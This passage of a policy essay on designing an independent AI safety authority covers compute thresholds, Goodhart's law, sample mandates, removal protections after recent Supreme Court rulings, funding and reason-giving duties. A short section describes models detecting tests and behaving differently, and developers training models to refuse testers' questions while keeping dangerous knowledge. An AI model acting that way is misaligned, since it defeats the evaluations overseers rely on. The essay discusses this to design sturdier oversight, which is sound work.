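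A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which describes compute thresholds well. Compute is only loosely related to danger. A model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to write advertisements. For this reason, Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

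The relation between training compute and ability also weakens over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Models as dangerous as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover would then fall below it. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models from small companies. Developers can also make a model more capable with little extra training compute, by training it on the answers of a larger model or by letting it spend longer on each question after training.

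Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models a body must test, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, but it is a poor way to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

### How a measure gets worse when people aim at it

In the 1970s Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when a government uses it for control. This happened in Britain after the government set targets in 1980 for the growth of the money supply, expecting them to control inflation. Money grew much faster than the targets allowed, yet inflation fell sharply over the next three years. Britain eventually dropped the money targets and in 1992 began targeting inflation itself.

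An AI body cannot make the same change, because it cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe as statisticians observe prices. It has to rely on tests, and developers have strong reasons to pass them. They can lower a model's risk score by making the model safer, or by training it to refuse the kinds of questions that testers ask while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

Developers can weaken a test without meaning to cheat. Suppose a test passes a dangerous model one time in five. A developer whose model fails makes a small change and tries again. If each result is independent and none of the changes makes the model safer, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

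AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear plants in one respect: a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, while a pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants raised this concern, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticizes current oversight for relying on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

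A mandate can slow this decline by requiring the body to keep some test questions secret, limit how often a developer may retry, and have separate testers examine models after release. It should also let the body replace a test quickly, because developers will have years to train for a particular exam if the legislature writes it into law.

### Two sample mandates

A poor mandate for an AI body might read:

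> The Authority shall promote safe, trustworthy and innovative AI. It shall protect the public from unacceptable risks, having regard to economic growth, national security and the interests of workers, and may take any steps it considers appropriate.

Most legislators could vote for this, because it commits them to almost nothing. The Authority's members would have to decide which risks are "unacceptable" and how many jobs a safer model is worth. They could block a model for safety or approve it for growth, and nobody could show that they had failed.

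A better mandate might read:

> 1. **Purpose.** The Authority shall prevent AI models from helping anyone carry out an attack that kills more than 10,000 people, anywhere in the world.
> 2. **Objectives.** It shall ensure that all models released in this country together add less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an attack. Subject to that, it shall keep delays and costs as low as it can.
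> 3. **Powers.** It may test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any smaller model it has reason to think dangerous. It may require safeguards, delay a release or forbid it.
> 4. **Boundaries.** It may not change the limit in clause 2 or use its powers to protect jobs, favor domestic companies or control opinions.
> 5. **Measure.** Each year it shall publish its risk model, the capability lines that follow from it, and the range of uncertainty. Testers whom the Authority does not appoint shall check a sample of released models against those lines, using questions that developers have not seen.
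> 6. **Misses.** If the testers find a released model over a line without effective safeguards, or the Authority's estimate of the total risk exceeds the limit, the Authority shall write to the legislature within 30 days. It shall explain the cause, the remedy and how long the remedy will take, and write again after three months if the problem remains.

The numbers are examples, and another legislature might choose a stricter limit or count smaller attacks. Clause 2 puts safety first and sets a numerical limit for it, so the Authority cannot quietly trade safety for lower costs. Clause 3 uses compute only to decide which models to test. Clause 4 leaves the limit to the legislature.

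Clause 6 is a weaker version of the Bank of England's open letter requirement. The Bank must write when a separate office publishes an inflation figure too far from target. The independent testers can force the Authority to write, but only about models that cross the Authority's own lines. The Authority produces the estimate of total risk itself, so it could avoid a letter by making its risk model more optimistic. Legislators would need outside experts to examine the risk model each year, paying particular attention when a new assumption brings the estimate just below 0.01%.

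## Appointing and protecting the members

A clear mandate does little good if the people applying it fear for their jobs or hope for better ones. A member of an AI authority might approve a dangerous model because the president has threatened to dismiss anyone who blocks it, or because the member hopes for a well-paid job with the developer. The second is called capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

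Legislators have five main ways to protect a body, and most of them work against only one of these threats.

| Choice | Threat | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Several members instead of one | Both | Anyone who wants a decision has to win over a majority |
| Long, staggered terms | Political pressure | One president can fill only a few seats |
| Dismissal only for stated reasons | Political pressure | Members can vote against the president and keep their jobs |
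| Funding outside the yearly budget | Political pressure | Politicians cannot punish a decision by cutting the budget |
| Rules on past and future employers | Capture | Members have less to gain from pleasing a company |

If terms end at even intervals and everyone serves in full, a simple formula gives the number of seats a president can fill in four years:

*seats filled = 4 × number of members ÷ length of a term in years*

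The Fed's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a president fills two seats in one four-year term. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, so a president fills about three. A president can therefore appoint a majority of the FTC within one term just by waiting for members' terms to expire, but needs two terms to do the same at the Fed.

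In practice, members often leave early. Lisa Cook first joined the Fed's board to finish the last two years of somebody else's term. An AI body would probably lose members faster, because companies could offer them much more money.

### Whether pressure works on protected officials

The Fed's governors have strong legal protection, but politicians still pressure them. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used three AI models to sort 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025, keeping an event only if at least two of the models agreed on it. They found 923 times a politician commented on the Fed, then separated sitting officials who wanted lower interest rates from those who wanted higher ones.

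Each public demand for lower rates reduced the rate that traders expected over the next three months by about one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. A normal cut is 25 basis points, so this is equivalent to a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of a cut at the next meeting. Demands for higher rates had no detectable effect. If traders fully trusted the Fed's independence, neither kind should have moved their expectations.

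The effect is small, and expected inflation didn't change, so traders seem to think the Fed will concede a little but still control prices. The effect also isn't unique to Trump, since the estimate was larger outside his presidencies.

Politicians tend to ask for lower rates when the economy is weak, so traders may be reacting to the weakness. Baretti and colleagues reply that the effect was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, which would be odd if traders were reacting only to the economy. But governors who share the president's outlook may cut rates out of agreement rather than pressure. If so, a president gets more from choosing the members than from pressuring them.

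Other studies they summarize found larger effects. Havrilesky (1995) counted signals from the administration in *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1964 to 1991 and found that each additional signal was associated with a change of about five basis points in the Fed's actual rate. Binder (2021) studied 118 central banks and found that inflation tended to be higher after politicians pressed for lower rates. This correlation may not be causal, since governments that bully their central banks may also run large deficits. Still, many of those banks have weaker protection than the Fed, so pressure could plausibly do more damage there.

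### Slaughter and the chain of dependence

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of independent agencies.

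Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, gave a democratic argument as well as a historical one. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power answer to the president, who answers to the voters. James Madison called this a "chain of dependence" in 1789. In Roberts's view, if the president cannot dismiss an official, voters who object to the official's decisions have nobody to vote out. He added that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress often gains the influence the president loses.

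Tucker would address the same problem by delegating less and writing the goal into law. Roberts's remedy is simpler, but it gives voters less control than it seems to, because they get one vote every four years on everything a president does, and a second-term president cannot run again. In *A President Unbound*, Chemerinsky (2026) objects that Roberts's argument assumes commissioners use the president's power, when they may be using Congress's.

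Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed that accountability to the president is valuable. But she argued that stability and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to balance these values. She pointed out that presidents already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair.

Her most practical point was that the other protections, including the rules for filling seats, depend on the limits on dismissal. The law allows no more than three FTC commissioners from one party, but a president can get around this by firing everyone from the other party. A president can also fire a member weeks into a seven-year term, or fire members until only one is left. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two of its five commissioners.

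### Cook and the exception for the Fed

Trump tried to fire Cook in August 2025, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. The law lets the president remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while the case continues.

Roberts also wrote this opinion, and he held that Cook was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. Courts may also review the president's reasons. "Cause" is a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind.

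The government had not challenged the law itself, but the majority upheld it on historical grounds. They saw the Fed as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept out of the president's control.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, where she wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension". Under *Slaughter*, any agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. The Fed does this too, and Sotomayor noted that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Barrett asked. She did not say that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional, but she thought the justices should have waited for a case in which someone had argued the point.

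Her objection is hard to answer. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank because he feared that suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. This early version of the commitment argument applies to any promise that people must be able to rely on. The majority instead based the exception on the Fed's historical lineage, which a new agency cannot have. If it had used Hamilton's reason, other agencies could have tried to show that the exception covered them.

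Even the Fed's protection is not secure. The White House has created a committee to consider whether there is cause to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to December 14. The courts have yet to decide whether the allegation against Cook is true and whether it would justify dismissing her.

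### What the rulings mean for an AI body

An AI body that forbids releases and fines companies would be enforcing a law against private parties, so under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for precedents from the country's early years when considering further exceptions, and AI testing has no obvious one. Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposes a five-member commission but calls it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make the commission independent. Sotomayor expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lose its independence as well.

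Giving the job to the Fed would probably not work either. The majority in *Cook* was careful not to suggest that Congress could assign the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

Congress might still be able to protect testers from dismissal. The Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished powers to investigate and inform from powers to enforce. Testers with secure jobs could therefore examine each model and publish their findings, and an official the president can dismiss would decide how to respond.

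The Supreme Court would probably object if Congress made a bad test result block a model's release automatically. In 1986 it struck down a law for the same reason, because the law required the president to make budget cuts worked out by an officer whom only Congress could remove. Protected testers could therefore embarrass a president who allowed the release of a dangerous model, but they could not prevent it.

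### Substitutes for protection from dismissal

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options still open to Congress. One is a quorum requirement, which stops a body from acting when it has too few members. Another is a supermajority rule, which gives the minority a veto if the body is balanced between the parties.

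Whether these rules help depends on what happens when the body cannot act. Suppose an AI authority has five members, and the law bars the release of any model above a capability threshold unless four of them approve it. A president who wants a model released fires two members who object. The other three cannot produce four votes, so the model stays blocked until the Senate confirms replacements. If the law instead allowed every release unless four members voted to forbid it, firing any two members would leave the authority unable to block a release until they were replaced.

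Under the stricter version, dismissing members remains legal but is much less useful to a president. However, this version could hold up harmless models for months. A president who disliked AI companies could fire two members and halt all releases above the line. Something similar happened when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025. The board lacked a quorum for most of that year, leaving many workers and employers waiting for decisions.

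Senate confirmation lets senators block appointments to the body but not removals from it. A president gains less by firing members if the Senate refuses to confirm loyalists to replace them, but the Senate is less likely to refuse when the president's party controls it.

Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly pledge to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the pledge, but Sunstein thinks it could still be important, and a president who broke it would at least have to explain why. However, the pledge has the same commitment problem that insulation is meant to solve. A president might make it sincerely, then regret it when the authority blocked a model the army wanted. It also would not bind the next president.

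A private organization could choose its own members, and the president could not fire them, but it could not forbid a release by itself. If a law made its decisions binding, courts would consider its powers as well as its legal form. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, as a private nonprofit corporation in 2002, but the Supreme Court still struck down part of its members' protection against removal in 2010. A voluntary body avoids this problem, but it works only as long as the companies cooperate. It therefore faces less political pressure but a greater risk of capture.

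*Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so a state such as California could still try to protect the members of its own AI body, but Congress could override the state's rules.

Requiring a supermajority to approve dangerous models looks like the most useful of these options, provided legislators accept the delays. The pledge has little downside and is worth having, but a company deciding whether to invest in safeguards would be unwise to rely on it.

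### Protection in other countries

Britain's Parliament can protect officials from dismissal by passing an ordinary law, and can remove the protection the same way. The European Union's protection for its central bankers is much harder to undo. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, and only if the bank's governing bodies ask it to. This rule is part of the EU treaties, which governments can normally change only if every member state agrees.

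EU law also protects some ordinary regulators, but a court ruling can come too late to get them their jobs back. Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's term early when it reorganized the office in 2012. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that ending the term early was illegal, but by then somebody else had the job, and the supervisor did not return.

### Finding members who are not too close to the industry

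Even perfect protection from the president would not reduce capture, and could make it worse, because a president could no longer dismiss members who had become too friendly with the companies.

This is a particular problem for AI, because most people able to judge the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Those companies have the models, the computing power and the money. A biologist can learn about vaccines at a university, but few people outside the companies get to see how a leading AI model behaves before anyone adds safeguards.

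Alesina and Tabellini argue for delegating to officials partly because officials want to impress future employers. If those employers are the companies that the officials judge, this ambition could make the officials lenient. A company might instead prefer to hire the person who found a flaw that its own testers had missed, but legislators should not rely on that.

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. Suppose a member still owns $5 million of shares in a former employer, and blocking its new model would reduce the company's value by 4%. Blocking the model would cost the member $200,000. Blocking a competitor's model might raise the value of the member's shares, so members should have to sell their shares in every AI company, including those they never worked for.

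Rules about past employers need to be narrower. Suppose three of an authority's five members come from three different AI companies. If each stays out of decisions about their own former company, at least four members can vote on any decision. If each also has to stay out of decisions about that company's competitors, only two members can vote on decisions about any of the three companies, and the authority can hardly function.

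Members' future employment is harder to regulate. A two-year ban on working for a developer would help stop companies from rewarding a favorable vote with a job, but two years is a long time in AI, and a mid-career researcher might refuse to join on those terms. The authority could pay former members during the ban. It could also recruit people near the end of their careers for a single long term, although someone who left the industry years ago may not understand current models well.

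The members do not all need the scarcest skills. One or two could have recent experience in an AI company, while the others could know about biological weapons, statistics or the regulation of other dangerous technologies. A majority would then have no ties to the industry. The authority would still need skilled staff to run the tests. AI companies would try to hire the same people, so it would have to pay well above normal government salaries for some jobs.

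### Who should pay

The body could get its money from a yearly vote of the legislature, from fees for each test, or from a levy on the whole industry. With a yearly vote, the body does not depend on the companies for money, but legislators can cut its budget after an unpopular decision. The companies can also lobby for a cut, so public money does not fully protect the body from industry.

Fees are fair in one sense, since the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. But they are dangerous if companies can choose who tests them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. An AI authority with no competitors would avoid this problem, as long as companies had to pay whether or not their models passed.

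Fees can still give companies influence over how a regulator works. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. The money pays for more reviewers and has made reviews faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the companies over its targets, including how quickly it will finish reviews.

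The law would set the total levy and divide it among the developers. For example, an authority might need $300 million a year, shared in proportion to the computing power each developer uses for training. A company using 40% of that computing power would pay $120 million. If it left the country, the others would pay more and the authority's income would stay the same, so no single company could threaten its budget. Sunstein raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to pay, but is unsure about it.

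A levy protects a body from politicians only if the body can spend the money without a yearly vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides how large the budget is. Congress could give up that control. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's right to draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress could probably still protect a new US body by funding it without a yearly vote.

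A president can also get around the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's independent funding by installing a head who doesn't request it. In January 2018, the acting head Trump had installed asked the Fed for no money for the next quarter and ran the bureau from its reserves. An AI authority would be safer if it received its levy automatically.

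## Making the body give reasons and publish its evidence

An AI authority whose members are secure in their posts and which has its own income could still forbid a model's release without explaining why. The developer would not know what to fix, and the public could not tell whether the members had followed the evidence, misread it or favored a competitor. Legislators can prevent this by imposing a reason-giving duty, which legally requires the body to justify its decisions by the evidence and the law, with its reasons open to review.

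### Why reasons help to justify unelected power

Legislators do not have to explain the laws they pass, because they can say they won election on their promises. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argues in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018) that unelected officials cannot say this, so their authority depends much more on the reasons they give.

Suppose the authority blocks a model and explains that novices who used it completed a dangerous step a third more often than novices who did not, and that the law forbids releasing such a model without safeguards. Everyone can see which law the members applied and which facts they relied on. The developer can rerun the test or argue that the law means something else. The duty to give reasons also restrains the members before they publish anything, because a member who only suspects that a model is dangerous has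 to look for evidence and may find none.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to people they cannot control, however good those people's decisions are. Citizens have to live under the decisions, so they should be able to see for themselves that the decisions are at least reasonable. But deference need not be blind. A patient who defers to a surgeon can still ask what the operation is for and get a second opinion. Published reasons give citizens a similar way to check decisions, provided somebody they trust can understand the reasons.

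That condition is hard to meet. Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, point out that outsiders often cannot interpret the data a central bank publishes, while the people who can are often close to the bank. They call for "competent antagonism", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find an institution's blind spots, and propose an independent advisory board for the European Central Bank (ECB). An AI authority could pay a few university researchers to look for flaws in each important draft decision, and publish their criticisms alongside the final version. It would be hard to find researchers who know the leading models well and do not depend on the companies that build them.

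A skeptic would add that a clever official can find respectable reasons for almost anything after making up their mind. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Documents later showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court called the explanation contrived, and the census went ahead without the question.

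The official file alone would not have exposed Ross, so a court needs the power to demand more documents when it has grounds to suspect a false explanation. Officials who give false reasons are still somewhat constrained, because the reasons have to be consistent with the evidence and with the next decision.

### The duty step by step

US agencies have worked under a version of this duty since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An AI authority that wanted to change a capability line would go through six steps:

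1. It gives notice by publishing the proposed line, its reasons and the studies behind it.
2. Anyone may comment in writing, including developers, vaccine researchers and worried citizens.
3. It keeps a record of all the evidence and comments it considered.
4. It answers every serious objection.
5. It explains its final decision using only what is in the record.
6. A court reviews whether the authority did all this, and sends the decision back if it did not.

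Judges can check these steps even if they cannot test a model themselves. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that procedural requirements make up for what courts do not know about a subject. Caputo suggests similar duties where AI systems help work out a risk threshold, though an accountable person might still decide whether to accept the threshold.

In 1977 an American appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration rule for whitefish because the agency had not answered an objection or published the research it relied on. The rule required companies to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. Whitefish processors had objected that so much heat would ruin their product. An AI developer could similarly object that a safeguard would make its model useless.

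The rule that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, and said that earlier court rulings on the duties of managers required this. The Supreme Court held that those rulings did not require the refusal, and it declined to look for a better justification on the commission's behalf.

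The commission then reached the same result for different reasons. The managers had won a chance to contest those reasons, but the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983) shows how closely courts may examine an agency's reasons. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The Reagan administration dropped the order in 1981. Carmakers planned to use detachable belts, and the safety agency doubted that people would keep them attached. All nine justices agreed that the agency had ignored an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. They left open whether cars should have airbags but required the agency to reconsider its decision.

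An agency must therefore explain abandoning a safety rule just as it must explain adopting one. This duty would matter a great deal to an AI authority under pressure to relax a rule. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, added that a new administration may legitimately see costs and benefits differently, as long as it stays within the law.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Unlike the American duty, it covers legislation too. The statement must be clear enough for the people affected to understand it and for a court to review the act, but it need not discuss every fact or objection. EU judges are more demanding when an institution has a lot of discretion. In 1991 they overturned a decision to charge customs duty on a Munich university's Japanese electron microscope because the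 European Commission had consulted experts who lacked the relevant scientific knowledge, had given the university no chance to put its case, and had not properly explained its decision.

All this takes time. Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that lawsuits helped push the American car safety agency from writing rules toward recalling defective cars. They thought recalls did less for safety. An AI authority that needed two years to change a line would fall far behind the models. It could follow all six steps when it sets or changes a line, give shorter reasons for decisions about individual models, and in an emergency act first and explain within 30 days.

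### When two courts disagreed about the ECB's reasons

In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds to raise inflation, which was well below its target. By late 2019 it had bought about €2.1 trillion worth. A group of Germans complained to their country's constitutional court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy into economic policy, which is mainly the job of national governments.

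EU law requires the ECB's actions to be proportionate, meaning they must suit their aim and go no further than necessary. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the purchases in December 2018. It reasoned that because monetary policy depends on complex forecasts, judges should step in only if the ECB has made an obvious error. It also found that the ECB had satisfied Article 296, partly through its press conferences and published accounts of meetings.

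On May 5, 2020, the German Constitutional Court rejected that judgment by seven votes to one. It held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefit of higher inflation against the side effects of its purchases, such as lower returns for savers, higher house prices and cheap loans that kept failing companies alive. The court did not conclude that these side effects were too large. It gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed them, or Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

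The Court of Justice replied that only it can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, because the law would otherwise differ between countries. Heldt and Herzog quote a description of the German ruling as "a bomb under the EU legal order".

In June 2020 the ECB's governing council discussed the side effects of its purchases and published an account of the discussion. The ECB also let the German government and parliament see internal documents. Parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. The ruling may have had some lasting effect, because the ECB's 2021 strategy includes an assessment of whether its decisions are proportionate, though a skeptic could say that the ECB had merely supplied reasons five years late.

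The German judges had a good argument against the Court of Justice. If a central bank only has to name a monetary aim and avoid obvious errors, courts will rarely find that it has gone too far. But how much savers should lose for the sake of higher inflation is a value choice. By telling the ECB to weigh those losses against its inflation aim, the German court invited an insulated body to make that choice, provided it wrote down its reasons.

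A developer whose model an AI authority had blocked could likewise ask where the authority had weighed the medicines the model might have helped discover. If the mandate puts a risk limit first and the harm from delay second, the authority could answer that the legislature had already settled the matter. The law should also name one court that has the final word.

### What publicity does to a debate

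Publishing reasons after a decision is different from publishing what members said while making it. The Fed provides unusually good evidence about publishing deliberations.

In October 1993, most members of the Fed's rate-setting committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings going back to 1976. They had believed that staff recorded over the tapes after writing the minutes. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

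In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said before and after this discovery. They used a computer program to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, such as inflation or banking, so that they could measure how many topics each member covered and how closely members' topics matched.

A simple comparison of the two periods would be misleading, because the economy also changed after 1993. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that people who still have a reputation to make should react more strongly to publicity. Suppose newer members cited 4 figures per meeting before the change and 7 after it, while experienced members went from 5 to 6:

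*effect of publicity = (7 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 2*

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, drops out.

They found two opposing effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more data, which suggests they had prepared more carefully. But when it discussed what to do about interest rates, they spoke up less and stayed closer to the topics the chairman raised. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had already found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993.

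Hansen and colleagues also measured whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. The measure covers what members discussed, so it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

Members became more cautious even though nobody would read their words for five years, so a delay does not fully protect frank debate. An AI authority could instead publish its evidence and reasons at once, along with minutes that report every argument without naming who made it. Members who disagreed with the decision could still sign a dissent.

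### Evidence that could help an attacker

A central bank's evidence about inflation is fairly harmless to publish, but an attacker could use an AI authority's evidence to learn which model to use, which step of making a weapon the model helps with most, and how to get around its safeguards.

Biologists have already had this problem. In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to remove details from papers about bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The board wanted researchers who needed the details to get them, but officials could not find a workable way to give the details only to those researchers. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board dropped its objections, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. An AI authority should therefore set up a way to share dangerous evidence with the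 people who need it before it has such evidence.

Commercial secrets, such as training methods and customer lists, are easier to handle because the authority rarely needs them to explain a decision. For example, a developer's customer list does not affect whether its model can help novices make a weapon.

Secrecy about details can also hide value choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes an example from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so if it refuses during a test of its abilities, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes at the task. This sensibly risks exaggerating the danger to avoid missing it, but it is a judgment about which mistake is worse. OpenAI's report did not distinguish that judgment from a technical decision.

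Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, to list the points at which developers make such judgments and have the developers explain each one. An AI authority could do the same for its own tests. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the authority's explanation of how it counts refusals.

### The unpublished US framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days, and "trusted partners" would then get it before the public. The administration kept the framework secret, which goes well beyond withholding test questions, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to see it. Its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), points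 out that the order classified only the method for deciding which models qualify.

Officials finished the framework around August 1 and showed it to selected companies three days later. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also attended and that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The president's order did not require officials to publish them.

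People who attended told reporters what the framework covers. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Even a company that had read the framework might not know whether its next model would qualify.

More than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies while everyone else works without seeing the framework, as Stan (2026) recounts in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Protect Democracy added that state legislators, investors and independent testers were making decisions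 without knowing the federal rules.

The lawsuit has produced very little so far. In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, suggested they might be the policy itself. On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the grounds, which include national security, confidential business information and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them by early November.

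Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Most of the 30 records are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model, and the government says it compiled the list of partners from confidential customer lists. Spies could also use the records to find out who has early access to a powerful hacking tool.

A description of how the review works or how a company becomes a trusted partner seems much less useful to an attacker. In August an unnamed official said that although the material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was relying on an exemption that covers only classified information. The public cannot tell whether the official was wrong or somebody classified the framework later. A legislature that wants an AI body to give reasons should therefore require them by statute and include a short list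 of what the body may withhold.

### Comparing the remedies

A body can explain itself without publishing everything it knows.

| Remedy | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons with a sealed annex | The decision, the argument and rounded results | The body may put embarrassing material in the annex |
| Security-cleared reviewers | An outside opinion on the secret evidence | Few people qualify, and they may depend on the government |
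| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | It comes too late to contest the decision, and some evidence stays dangerous |

The quickest remedy is to put sensitive evidence in a sealed annex, which a court can read if somebody challenges the decision. To discourage abuse, the law could require the body to list each item it withholds and give a reason, and let a judge order the item's release. The government's October letter included such a list, but left out the public reasons as well as the sensitive evidence.

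Reviewers can check a sealed annex before anyone goes to court. British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who see secret evidence against a person and argue on that person's behalf, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with the person. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell people subject to strict anti-terrorism controls enough about the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions. An AI developer should get at least that much information. The authority might withhold the test questions, but it should tell the developer which ability worried it and how the model scored.

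The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar check on the US framework. Under the president's order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the secret standard and then decides which models meet it. The paper recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. The centers have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they rely on government contracts, so they may be more willing to contradict a company than to contradict the officials who fund them.

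Delaying publication works well for evidence that stops being dangerous. Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI authority could likewise publish a way around a model's safeguards once the developer had blocked it. But instructions that help someone grow a virus will be just as useful to an attacker in ten years, so they belong in a sealed annex with no release date.

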